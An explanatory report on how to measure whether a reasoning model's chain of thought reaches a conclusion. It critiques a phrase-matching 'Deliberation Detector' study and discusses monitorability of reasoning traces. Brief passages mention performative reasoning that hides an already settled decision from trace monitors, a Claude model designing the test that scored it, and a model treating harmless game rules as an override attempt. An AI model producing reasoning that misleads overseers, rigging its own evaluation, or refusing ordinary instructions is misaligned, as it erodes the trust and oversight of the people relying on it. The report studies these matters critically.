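# Measuring whether a model's reasoning trace reaches a conclusion

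## What it means for a reasoning trace to reach a conclusion

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long working text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. Examples include DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and OpenAI's o-series. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, which rewards working text that led to a correct answer. The final answer is the part the user asked for, such as a number, a multiple-choice letter or a move in a game. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) represents the whole output as a trace R, made up of sentences R₁ to Rₙ, followed by an answer A, with a pair of tags around the trace. Researchers can insert the closing tag after any sentence to end the trace early and see what answer the model gives.

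Traces often read like an argument in which the model proposes an option, writes "wait", raises an objection, turns to a different option and then returns to the first. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, reported that traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B contain far more questioning, shifting of viewpoint and reconciling of viewpoints than the output of comparable models without reasoning training. They argued that this inner dialogue helps explain the models' accuracy. Videnov (2026), in *The Parliament Inside*, ran models through betting-style games, reported that only 1 to 21% of their internal debates reach an explicit resolution, and called the rest "performative".

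A reasoning trace can "reach a conclusion" in at least four senses: the text states a decision, the answer stops changing, the model has internally committed to an answer, or the deliberation affected what the model decided. Each can hold without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

### Why anyone asks

Safety researchers read traces to catch misbehaviour that the final output does not show. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions it requires, including that the text match the computation the model performed. The newest models are harder to monitor this way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports lower monitorability than for its predecessor,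 and Davies and Bearman cite a similar admission by Google DeepMind about Gemini 4 Argon. A monitor that reads only the text will also flag a decision late, or miss it, if the model settles on an action well before any sentence mentions it.

Other researchers want to save computation. Generating each token (a word or piece of a word) takes time and energy, and tokens written after the answer has settled are unnecessary if one only wants the answer. Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its answer last changed.

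A reasoning trace may also be performative, meaning that it reads as deliberation although the model's answer is already settled. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a good deal of performative reasoning on easy recall questions and much less on graduate-level science. Whether reasoning is performative depends on what happens inside the model as it produces the text, so a count of debates that lack a closing sentence cannot establish it alone.

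### A bet of 10

Suppose a model holds a stake of 100 and may bet up to 20 of it on a coin that favours heads. Here is an invented trace:

(1) The coin favours heads, so betting has positive expected value.
(2) Should I bet 20 or 10?
(3) But losing 20 would leave me little to bet with later.
(4) Betting 10 halves both the possible gain and the possible loss.
(5) I can't learn anything from past flips.
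(6) The rules allow any whole number up to 20.
(7) The answer must be in JSON.
Output: bet 10.

The trace never states a decision such as "so I will bet 10", so readers have to infer one. Most will place it at sentence (4), although that sentence alone is neutral, since halving a bet halves both the expected gain and the possible loss. It reads as a decision because it follows an objection in sentence (3) to the risk of betting 20, and because nothing later reopens the question; sentences (5) to (7) cover only routine details.

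### The text states a decision

Showing that a trace states a conclusion requires only its text, a rule for what counts as a conclusion, and some check that people applying the rule agree. The rule matters most. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, define an answer proposal as a sentence that contains an answer value and after which the model could plausibly stop within a sentence or two. The sentence must arrive at the answer, so "Maybe the answer is X" does not qualify, and neither does a sentence about checking whether X is right.

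Sentence (4) is a hard case under this definition. It contains the value 10, and the model could stop there without the trace seeming incomplete. But the model only considers a stake of 10 and doesn't quite settle on it, so a lenient labeller would accept the sentence as a conclusion and a strict one would not. The trace contains no words like "therefore", so a method that searches for them would label the choice between 10 and 20 as unresolved.

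Stricter rules have problems too. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) count a textual commitment only if a concluding sentence names the action the model eventually takes and no later sentence mentions a different one. Applied mechanically to the bet, the second condition would fail because sentence (6) mentions 20, even though it does so only as the upper limit.

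A trace can also continue after it states a decision. In the traces that Cheng and colleagues collected from three open models, about 87% contained a single distinct answer, yet the models proposed answers roughly eight times per trace. The stated decision may also differ from the output. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) gives a minimal example in which a model correctly derives x = 5 and then concludes that x = 7. Some traces end on more than one option without a clear preference, often enough that *Beg to Differ* (2025) has an error category for them.

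### The answer stops changing

To find when a model settled on its answer, a researcher has to cut the reasoning trace after each sentence and require an answer immediately, because reading the trace cannot show this. The commitment point is the place in the trace after which these forced answers no longer change.

The bet shows how little the text constrains the series of forced answers. The three invented series below all fit the same seven sentences and the same final bet.

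| Trace cut after sentence | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection changes the bet | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bet never changes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bet changes at the last moment | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

In the top row, the answer settles at sentence (3), one sentence earlier than a reader would think. In the middle row, it settles before the model starts writing. In the bottom row, it stays the same through the objection and the supposed verdict and changes only at a remark about file formats, where a reader relying on the text would not expect it to change.

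Real models can commit to an answer early or late in a trace. *Concise-9B* (2026), a project to shorten a reasoning model's thinking, found that half of the model's traces had a fixed answer within the first 36% of the thinking. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) had a model play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Its choice settled at a median of 98% of the way through the trace. This setting is closer to the betting example than a quiz is. Part of the difference between the two results may come from how settling was measured, because Das and Dube describe it as the point where the probabilities stop deviating from their final values, which is a stricter test than whether the top answer stays the same.

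*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) defines the commitment point as the first point at which cutting off the trace and forcing an answer yields the correct one. This definition requires an answer key, and it allows the forced answer to change at later cuts.

### The model has committed internally

A stable forced answer can reflect a weak preference. If a model gives 10 a probability of 0.4 at every cut and spreads the rest thinly over other stakes, 10 will always be the most likely answer, though it would be odd to describe the model as committed. Okcu and colleagues measured both the stability and the strength of a model's preference as it navigated a small grid maze. The preferred move stopped changing at a median of 49% of the trace, while its probability rose above 0.8 for good only at 65%. Even where the probability of the eventual move exceeded 0.9, the preference switched at least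 once more in about 9% of cases.

Those probabilities come from interrupting the model and forcing it to answer. Evidence about the model's internal state has to come from its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the text. Researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the coming answer from the activations without interrupting the model. Words like "commitment" and "belief" are shorthand here for what a probe can recover, and imply nothing about whether the model has experiences.

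A successful probe is weaker evidence than it seems, because the activations also encode whatever the model has just written. After sentence (4) of the betting trace, a probe that finds "10" may be detecting only the word "10". Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found this problem in traces about software vulnerabilities. Their probes detected which reasoning steps a trace contained with scores of 0.84 to 0.98, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but classifiers that saw only the text did about as well. In the betting trace, a probe would be informative before sentence (2), when no stake has yet appeared. A confident and accurate prediction of 10 at that point would mean that the debate in sentences (2) to (4) was performative.

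### The deliberation made a difference

The last meaning is causal and concerns what the model would have done without the deliberation, or with a different one. Reading or probing a single trace can't establish this. Researchers have to change the trace and compare the results, preferably over many runs, because a model given the same prompt can bet 10 on one run and 20 on the next.

The simplest test compares a model's answers with and without the trace. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model built to predict events, and its immediate answer matched its usual answer after reasoning on 67% of questions. For those questions, the reasoning mostly confirmed a choice the model had already made, although it often raised the model's confidence. The answers differed on the remaining third, but the content of the reasoning may not be the cause. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study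 of when an assistant should step in, warns that cutting a trace also disrupts the format the model expects, which changes decisions by itself. It therefore compared truncated reasoning with neutral filler and found that the content still had a modest effect.

Whether deliberation changed an answer is also a separate question from whether it could have. The trace changed nothing for the model that would have bet 10 from the start, but that model might well bet 20 if someone replaced sentences (3) and (4) with a case for betting 20. Okcu and colleagues did something similar when they paired the prompt from one maze position with reasoning from another. The model then gave the move that fitted the transplanted reasoning a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67, against 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had originally made from the position in the prompt.

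None of the four meanings implies that the conclusion is good. Parekh and Goyal show this with proofs. A short, invalid proof can stop as soon as its answer has settled, while a valid one can go on to restate its answer at length. Similarly, a bet of 10 may be too small for this coin even if the trace reached it in all four senses.

### An answer comes out regardless

A model can give a final answer without having concluded anything, because the output format calls for a number and the model will generate one regardless. Imagine a model split almost evenly between betting 10 and 20. No sentence in its trace picks a stake, the answer it gives when forced to stop early keeps switching between the two until the last line, a probe finds no lean either way, and deleting the trace leaves the odds unchanged. The output will still contain a bet, and it will look the same as one the model had settled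 on from the beginning.

The maze study has the clearest real figures on how far the measures can diverge. All 1,276 decisions that Okcu and colleagues tracked ended in a move. All of them also have a commitment point, but the method guarantees this, because the final cut counts as the commitment point even if the preference flips just before the end. The count is therefore informative only when reported with the points' positions in the trace. Only 753 decisions had a textual commitment. That is 59% of all the decisions, but the fairer share is about 75%, because only 1,004 decisions had the sentence labels the rule needs. In all but one of the 753, the forced answer had settled before the sentence that stated it, by a median of 523 tokens. A researcher counting stated conclusions would report that a quarter or more of these decisions never resolved, while one forcing answers would report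 that they all did.

A trace may lack an answer because the model reaches its token limit. In *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026), where the limit was 8,192 tokens, 147 of 768 traces never closed their thinking and another five lacked a valid final choice. With a limit four times as high, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) obtained a usable answer from at least 93% of samples for every pairing of model and test set. A trace that stops at the limit has no ending to classify, so it is a mistake to count it as an unresolved debate.

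## Collecting traces and setting aside those that were cut off

The tests a researcher can run depend on how much of the reasoning trace the model's developer releases. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow the most tests. The researcher can keep every token of the trace, cut it at any sentence to force an answer, and record the model's activations. Most of the strongest models run only on their developers' servers, and researchers use them through an API, which lets programs send prompts and receive text. An API may return the full trace, a summary written by another model, or no reasoning text. A summary is useful only for reading. Cutting it after a sentence and forcing an answer would reveal little, because the model being tested didn't write that sentence.

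### What developers return in late 2026

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, no setting returns the raw trace, only a summary written by a different model. On newer Claude models, the API omits even the summary unless the researcher asks for it, so a script that searches the empty field for phrases will find no debates even if the trace contained some. Asking the model to set out its reasoning in the answer is unreliable because several recent Claude models may refuse.

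Google (for its Gemini 2.5 and 3 series), OpenAI and xAI also return summaries at most. OpenAI supplies a summary only on request and may first require customers to verify their organisation. xAI encrypts the reasoning of its Grok models and offers readable summaries for Grok 4.7, according to its *Reasoning* page (updated November 2026). Anyone who runs OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, however, gets the raw trace, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* sets out a format for passing it on.

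The Chinese developers disclose more. DeepSeek returns the chain of thought of its V4 models in a field named "reasoning_content", according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*. Alibaba's Qwen models use the same field in one interface but return text labelled as a summary in another, according to Qwen's *Thinking*. Alibaba also releases open weights, including a version of its flagship Qwen3.8-Max. However, few teams can run a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that the open version lacks some capabilities of the hosted one.

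A field's name doesn't show whether it holds a full trace or a summary. Oracle's *New Summarized Thinking Traces for xAI Grok Code Fast 1* describes summaries that also arrive in "reasoning_content". Length is a better check. Google, OpenAI and xAI all report how many tokens a model used for reasoning, and if that count is 4,000 but the returned text is 300 tokens long, the text is a summary.

### Videnov's comparison mixed summaries with full traces

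For the two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Videnov's April 2026 comparison used summaries of the reasoning. Anthropic's older documentation already described the output of Claude 4 models as a summary, and its current guide confirms this for the two Claude models tested. Google returns only summaries for the series that includes Gemini 2.5 Flash. Videnov incorrectly describes this material as full chain-of-thought traces, and the project's website, also by Videnov, incorrectly lists Anthropic and Google among the providers that show full reasoning text.

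Other models in the comparison did expose their reasoning. Box, which offers Grok 3 Mini to its customers, lists the model's raw thinking traces as accessible. Apidog's *Reasoning*, a copy of an older xAI guide, covers the Mini Fast version that Videnov used. Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro prints a reasoning section before its answer, according to a copy of Perplexity's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

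| Model in the comparison | Reasoning text available |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary, with a more detailed opening |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summary |
| Grok 3 Mini Fast | Full trace |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, Qwen 3.5 122B | Full trace, except through the interface that returns summaries |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | Reasoning section before the answer |
| GPT-5.4 | No raw trace; Videnov analysed no text |

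Videnov left GPT-5.4 out of the analysis because OpenAI hides its reasoning. Summaries may have been available, since a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* mentions an improved summary system for GPT-5 models. If so, Videnov excluded OpenAI for withholding its traces but included two other companies that also withheld theirs.

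### Why phrase counts from summaries and traces are not comparable

A summary is meant to keep the main ideas, so it can leave out words like "wait" and mention an option once even if the model returned to it five times. In the betting trace from the previous section, the second sentence, "Should I bet 20 or 10?", contains "should I", one of the phrases that Videnov's detector treats as the start of a debate. A summary of the whole trace might read: "Compared bets of 10 and 20. Chose 10 to limit the possible loss." The detector would find no debate there because the question is missing. The summary also includes a choice that the trace never stated, so summarising can add a conclusion as well as remove the start of a debate.

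Companies' summaries differ in style too. The sample summary in Anthropic's guide, for a question about common divisors, is five short lines, nearly all arithmetic. The sample from xAI, for a physics problem, ends with a check of the result, "Yes, that makes sense." A phrase list would match more in the xAI sample, though this may be partly because the problems differ.

Even summaries from a single model may not be uniform. Anthropic warns that the first few lines of summaries from Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 are wordier than the rest. A summary may therefore preserve a short trace almost entirely but omit most of the hesitations in a long one, which would make the detected debate rate depend partly on trace length.

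In Videnov's results, the Claude models debate least and resolve their debates most often, while the Qwen models debate most and rarely resolve them. Summarising alone could produce a gap in that direction, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because Grok 3 Mini Fast scored close to the Claude models with its full trace. Running the detector on both the Qwen traces and summaries of them written by a language model could show how much summarising contributes. Without such a test, phrase counts support comparisons only between models whose traces are the same kind of text.

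### Choosing tasks and prompts

Questions with a checkable answer allow more tests than open decisions. With an answer key, a researcher can see whether a debate corrected a mistake or introduced one, and whether an answer forced halfway through the trace was already right. The choice of how much to stake in a betting game may have no single correct answer, so the researcher can track when the choice changes but often can't tell whether the change was an improvement.

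Very easy questions give a model little to debate and may produce no reasoning text. Claude models can skip thinking on a simple request, and the API then returns no reasoning block. Google's *Gemini が考えています*, a Japanese version of its guide, warns that a simple request may produce a block without a summary because the model did too little reasoning to summarise. Blank records need their own category because a missing summary does not prove that the model wrote no reasoning. Hard questions produce long traces, which are more likely to hit the token limit.

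A prompt can also give the model something unintended to argue about. Videnov found that in 39.9% of rounds, Perplexity's model treated the harmless game instructions as an attempt to override its purpose. In those rounds, "should I" may introduce a debate about whether to play at all. Videnov counted 1,275 debate episodes for this model but did not report how many were about the decision in the game. Reading a few dozen traces before counting would reveal this kind of problem.

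Runs of the same prompt differ, so researchers also need several traces per prompt. With 20 traces for each prompt, they can calculate the share that reach a conclusion, then average those shares across prompts. Adding prompts usually reduces the uncertainty more than adding runs, because 20 traces from one prompt are evidence about only that prompt. Videnov ran each Qwen model through the set of about 72 games once, Claude Sonnet three times, and Claude Opus five times. The lowest convergence rates in the comparison therefore come from single runs.

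Settings that control randomness also need checking. In its thinking mode, DeepSeek accepts a value for temperature, which normally affects how much a model's output varies, but ignores it without returning an error. Setting the temperature to zero therefore will not produce identical traces.

The output format can affect whether a trace states a conclusion. Videnov required answers in JSON, a structured format in which each piece of data has a named field. If one field is for the stake, the model can compare the options in its trace without stating a choice, then put the choice straight into that field. A phrase search of the trace alone would count it as unresolved, even though the decision appears on the next line. Running the same prompts with a free-text answer would show how much the format adds to the unresolved count. Sonar Reasoning Pro returns the reasoning and the JSON in one piece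 of text, so a faulty script can also attach the answer to the trace or lose the trace's last sentence.

### Setting a token limit

The same token limit can leave different models very different amounts of room. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the usual limit covers the reasoning and the answer together. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for both when starting out, and warns that a model can reach the limit before it writes any visible answer. The reseller APIYI found in *Qwen3.8-Max Is Live* (2026) that the limit for Qwen3.8-Max applied only to the visible answer. With the limit set to one token, the model still wrote 1,045 tokens of reasoning.

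Some limits cut off a trace without leaving an obvious sign. Qwen, for example, offers a separate budget for thinking, and a model that reaches it stops reasoning and answers at once. The response still contains a trace followed by a complete answer, so it looks normal. To catch these cases, the researcher has to compare the length of each trace with the budget and check whether its last sentence breaks off.

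### Screening the traces

Before counting conclusions, a researcher should separate traces that ended normally from those that hit the token limit, went into a loop, or contradict the answer that followed. Checking for the token limit takes no extra work, because most systems return a finish reason with each response, a code that shows whether the response ended naturally or was cut off by the limit. OpenAI marks responses that were cut off as "incomplete".

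A small experiment shows how much this code can matter. In *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction*, Rathva (2026) gave 15 competition problems to three open models (QwQ-32B, one from the DeepSeek family, and Phi-4-Reasoning-14B) with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Of the 45 traces, 12 ended naturally, and 11 of those gave the right answer. The models scored 4, 3 and 4 out of 15, also a total of 11, so on these figures none of the other 33 traces produced a correct answer.

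Rathva reports one wrong answer among the traces that ended naturally, but also lists among them a problem on which all three models gave the same wrong answer, which would make at least three. The limit was also very low for problems this hard, so the share of unfinished traces doesn't indicate how many would go unfinished under a higher limit.

Rathva's scoring procedure still extracted answers from the unfinished traces, using intermediate results that the models had not stated as conclusions. On one problem, the limit stopped two models one step short of the answer, and the extracted values had a reported confidence of 1.0. A data set that records only answers and confidence would not show that these traces had been cut off.

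Loops are harder to detect, because a model that repeats itself until the tokens run out gets the same finish reason as one that was still making progress. When Rathva had the models check each other's solutions, Phi-4 kept going back over its instructions and used all its tokens without doing any mathematics. A script can flag such traces by counting how many of the last sentences duplicate earlier ones. The threshold has to be fairly high, since models often repeat an answer in ordinary traces. Running the prompt again with a higher token limit also helps, because an unfinished argument will often reach its end, whereas a real loop will probably get longer.

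The last group consists of traces that end normally but contradict the submitted answer. On one problem, Rathva doubled the limit to 8,192 tokens, and QwQ-32B finished with 505 tokens left. In its trace, the model tested 34 as the answer and correctly showed that it failed, then submitted 34 anyway. The right answer was 797. At the lower limit, the problem had counted as a truncation, with an extracted answer of 16,777,192, so the contradiction became visible only when the model had enough tokens to finish. The DeepSeek model, also with 8,192 tokens, rejected its candidate when the check failed.

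To find contradictions, a researcher compares the last conclusion in the trace with the answer the model submits. This is impossible when the trace has no conclusion, as in the betting example, so those cases should be counted separately. If the trace clearly reaches one conclusion and the model submits a different answer, the trace can still count as converged in a rate based on the text, but it doesn't support a claim that the reasoning produced the submitted answer.

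### How unfinished traces lower a convergence rate

Suppose models A and B each produce 200 traces, with one debate episode per trace. Both resolve 40% of the debates in traces that end normally. Model B writes longer traces, and the length limit cuts off half of them in the middle of the debate.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 200 | 200 |
| Stopped by the limit during the debate | 10 | 100 |
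| Ended normally | 190 | 100 |
| Ended normally with a resolution | 76 | 40 |
| Convergence rate without the stopped traces | 40% | 40% |
| Convergence rate with stopped traces counted as undecided | 38% | 20% |

Counting the cut-off traces as undecided makes Model B look about half as decisive as Model A, even though the data differ only in how often each model's traces were cut off. Excluding those traces removes this error but can leave an unrepresentative sample, because the longest debates may be the hardest for the model to settle.

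The researcher can show how much this matters by calculating the rate twice, first assuming that none of the cut-off debates would have been resolved and then assuming that all of them would have. For Model A, the rate lies between 38% and 43%. For Model B, it lies between 20% and 70%, a range too wide to determine which model resolves more of its debates. Rerunning the prompts whose traces were cut off, with a higher limit, narrows the range. If a cut-off trace contains several debates, only the one in progress at the cutoff is missing its ending, so the earlier ones can stay in the count.

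Videnov gives no token limit and describes no screening for unfinished traces. Some of the debates counted as unresolved may have run out of tokens, and readers cannot estimate how many from the published figures.

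## Detecting debates and their endings with fixed phrases

The easiest way to count debates in a reasoning trace is to search the text for phrases people use when they argue with themselves, then for phrases they use when they make up their minds. Venelin Videnov of KALEI Research, LM Game Labs, did this in the April 2026 preprint that reported the figure of 1 to 21%. He tested the models on a platform also called KALEI.

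The platform makes models gamble on games that include roulette, dice, coin flips and versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Each combination of a game with particular rules and stakes counts as one environment, and a standard run covers about 72 of the 83 environments. The model receives the full rules, makes a decision, sees the outcome and decides again (KALEI, 2026). Some environments contain traps, such as a forced losing streak or a rule change partway through.

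Each decision is a round with its own reasoning text, so a run produces thousands of texts to search. Videnov's *Citation Hallucination and Identity Preservation in a Search-Native Reasoning Model* (2026), a companion study of Perplexity's model, reports about 4,000 rounds for each of five models.

### The six steps

Videnov's Deliberation Detector is a pattern-matching program that uses no language model. It works through each trace as follows:

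1. Split the text into sentences.
2. Look for an entry phrase, which opens a debate episode. The preprint lists "but wait", "on one hand", "should I" and "torn between".
3. Record positions, meaning an action verb with a target, such as "bet 10".
4. Count reversals, where the position flips.
5. Look for a resolution phrase. The preprint lists "therefore", "so I'll" and "final answer".
6. Close the episode at a resolution phrase, or after three or more sentences without a debate phrase.

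An episode counts as converged if it closes at a resolution phrase and as unresolved otherwise. As described, steps 3 and 4 do not affect that result. Even if the detector recorded a model moving from a bet of 20 to a bet of 10 and staying there, the episode would count as unresolved unless one of the listed phrases followed.

### The rates

The debate rate is the share of rounds that contain a debate. The convergence rate is the share of those debates that reach a resolution, as Videnov explains in *The Sonnet Surprise* (2026), a blog post about the two Claude models.

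| Model | Debate rate | Convergence rate | Runs | Resolved debates per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 21% | 3 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 19% | 5 | 1.9 |
| Grok 3 Mini Fast | 12% | 16% | 1 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 14% | 2 | 2.4 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 28% | 3.5% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 44% | 1% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 53% | 4% | 1 | 2.1 |
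| GPT-5.4 | no text | no text | 3 | – |

The right-hand column does not appear in the preprint. It multiplies the two rates, on the simplifying assumption that a round with a debate contains only one. (Perplexity's model averaged about 1.2.)

Per round, Qwen 3.5 122B writes phrases that mark the end of a debate about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 does. Videnov labels the Qwen model "Theatrical" and the Claude model "Decisive" because their convergence rates are 4% and 19%, but most of that gap arises because the detector finds debates in about five times as many of the Qwen model's rounds, which increases the denominator. A low convergence rate can therefore mean that a model leaves debates unresolved or that it often writes "should I". Only Qwen 3.5 27B also has clearly fewer of the ending phrases than the other models.

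Videnov's own companion preprint about the platform, *KALEI* (2026), also gets a denominator wrong. It describes Claude Sonnet 4.6 as converging on 21% of its reasoning traces, but the correct figure is 21% of its debates, or about 1.5% of its rounds. The debate rates are also hard to reconcile with the 18.2 episodes per environment that Videnov reports for Perplexity's model and calls the highest in the data set. If Qwen 3.5 122B debated in 53% of its 3,959 rounds, it must have had about 29 episodes per environment. Either the claim about Perplexity's model is wrong or the two figures count different things.

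The run counts also call for caution. *The Sonnet Surprise* attributes the Opus figures to 10 reasoning traces, whereas the preprint lists five runs. Videnov marks the four single-run profiles as preliminary. KALEI's scores can vary widely between runs. DeepSeek-Chat scored 26.7 for resource management in one run and 77.9 in the next, according to KALEI's *Cognitive Volatility* (2026). These scores measure how the model played, so they don't show how much a convergence rate would vary, but the variation is a good reason to repeat the Qwen runs before relying on them.

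### Videnov's reading and stated limitations

Videnov calls the unresolved debates performative and concludes, more broadly, that most reasoning in current models is rationalisation after the fact. The preprint describes a spectrum, with Qwen's "reasoning as theater" at one end and Claude's "genuine computation" at the other. It compares the unresolved debates to a person thinking through a decision they have already made on some level. It also reports that models that debate less make better decisions.

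Videnov acknowledges that keywords may miss nuanced debate, that the analysis covers only English, and that gambling games may favour some voices, the recurring points of view that the project assigns to each trace. Another limitation is that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, designed the detector. KALEI's *Opus and Sonnet, in dialog* (2026) includes an Opus-generated statement that Opus wrote the program.

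In another text, from KALEI's *Letters from the Leaderboard #1*, Opus raises the possibility that it designed a test it would do well on. It argues that a test biased towards Claude would have ranked Opus clearly above Sonnet, which didn't happen. This is a weak defence of the detector, because a phrase list that suits one Claude model's wording probably suits the other's, and the two have the highest convergence rates in the table. There is no evidence that the list was deliberately biased. Someone with no stake in the result could settle the matter by running their own phrase list on the same texts.

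### The 96% on the project's web page

The project's web page gives a different headline figure for the same finding, 96%, and a different sample of "forty-seven trials, nine labs, twenty agents". The preprint covers eight models from six laboratories, and its published rates are based on 14 runs. The page also refers to "multi-instance" reasoning, which would normally mean several copies of a model debating each other, but the experiments in the preprint used single models.

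Averaging the preprint's figures does not give the headline figure of 96% unresolved. The plain mean of the seven convergence rates is about 11%, or 89% unresolved. Pooling the debates, with the same number of rounds for each model, gives about 93% unresolved. Only Qwen 3.5 122B matches the headline exactly, with a convergence rate of 4%. The headline may be that model's result, or it may come from the larger sample, which the page does not break down.

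The denominator of the 96% also changes from page to page. KALEI's *The cognition lab research index* applies the figure to debates across six laboratories. *KALEI* applies it to AI "reasoning" in general, which doesn't match the data. Claude Opus 4.6 had a debate in only 10% of its rounds, and an unresolved debate in about 8%. Even for Qwen 3.5 122B, only about half of rounds had an unresolved debate.

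### Running the detector on the bet

The trace about staking 10 or 20 on a coin is short enough to check by hand. The table uses the phrases printed in the preprint, so a fuller list in the source code could give a different result.

| Sentence | Listed phrase | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| (1) The coin favours heads, so betting has positive expected value. | none | no episode |
| (2) Should I bet 20 or 10? | "should I" | episode opens |
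| (3) But losing 20 would leave me little to bet with later. | none | one sentence without a debate phrase |
| (4) Betting 10 halves both the possible gain and the possible loss. | none | two sentences |
| (5) I can't learn anything from past flips. | none | three sentences; episode closes, unresolved |
| (6) The rules allow any whole number up to 20. | none | no episode |
| (7) The answer must be in JSON. | none | no episode |

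The detector counts one debate and no resolutions, so the convergence rate is 0%. Sentence (3) is the only real objection in the trace, but the detector counts it towards closing the episode because it begins with "But" rather than the listed phrase "but wait".

Adding one sentence can change the result:

| Added sentence | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| So I'll bet 10. | after (4) | converged |
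| So I'll bet 10. | after (7) | unresolved |
| I'll go with 10. | after (4) | unresolved |
| Two losses would therefore cost 40. | after (3) | converged |

The decision to bet 10 counts if it comes right after sentence (4), but not if it comes at the end, because the episode has closed by then. "I'll go with 10" means the same thing, but its wording isn't on the list.

### A "therefore" that settles something else

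The sentence about two losses is a false positive. It is a side calculation that two losses of 20 total 40, and the choice between 10 and 20 is still open. The detector closes the episode there and marks it as converged.

Real traces contain the same pattern. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026), a study of how models backtrack, includes part of a trace in which Qwen3-8B works on a competition problem. The model writes "Therefore" and states, with a question mark, that an equation has no solution. On the next line it objects that this contradicts a known theorem. It then suspects an error in its first steps and uses a second "Therefore" to say where the mistake must be. Its final answer is 134, but the correct answer is 110. If an episode had been open at the first "Therefore", Videnov's detector would have recorded a resolution one line before the model began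 to take the claim back. The detector would also have missed the reconsideration that followed, because the model wrote "Wait, wait" and "Hold on", which are not among the printed entry phrases.

A more capable labeller doesn't solve this if its instructions contain the same ambiguity. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) uses GPT-5.5 to label each piece of a trace with one of six behaviours. The "conclusion" label covers final answers, intermediate results and signals that the model has finished. Labels like these can't be used to calculate a convergence rate, because the cost of two losses and the decision to bet 10 would both be labelled conclusions.

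The resolution list also misses ordinary ways of deciding. People seldom say "therefore" in conversation. *Causal Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (2026) reports 1,968 uses of "so" and one "therefore" in a corpus of dialogue. Models write more formally than people talk, especially about mathematics, but a trace that reads like someone thinking aloud may well end its debates with "so" or "okay, 10". Adding "so" to the list would catch some of those endings, but it would also match sentence (1) of the betting trace, which doesn't settle the stake.

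Entry phrases also cause errors. "Should I lose, I would have 80 left" contains "should I" and would register as the start of a debate, as would a question about how to format the JSON. Videnov interprets the debate phrases from Perplexity's model as the model listing what it would need to look up, without weighing alternatives. If so, the model's 3.5% convergence rate doesn't measure how often it resolves debates.

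A single word can account for most of the matches. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) used a list of 17 terms for self-reflection, and "wait" made up about 97.2% of the matches in DeepSeek-R1's output. Videnov's printed list has "but wait" and not "wait" alone, which could change the number of debates severalfold. The narrower phrase is defensible, because *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that "wait" and "try again" often produced false positives and kept its own list small for that reason.

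### Where an episode ends

The convergence rate measures how often a listed resolution phrase appears soon after the last debate phrase. The closing rule defines "soon" as within three sentences, which is short. The trace segments in *Routes of Reasoning*, which are sentences or clauses, have a median length of 16 tokens, so three of them come to about 50 tokens. The rule counts a debate as unresolved if a model asks whether to bet 10 or 20, spends five sentences calculating the odds and then writes "So I'll bet 10".

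The rule also lowers the rate by splitting one debate into several episodes. Suppose a model returns to the size of its bet four times, with five sentences of arithmetic between returns, and writes "So I'll bet 10" right after the fourth. The detector counts four episodes and one resolution, a rate of 25%, while a reader would probably see one debate that ended in a decision.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi used a much wider window for a similar purpose, grouping two backtracking steps if they begin no more than 500 words apart. Assuming ordinary sentence lengths, that rule would count the four returns above as one episode and give a convergence rate of 100% for the same text. But a wide window can join arguments about separate matters. When Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi counted even the mildest backtracking, nearly every event merged into one long chain.

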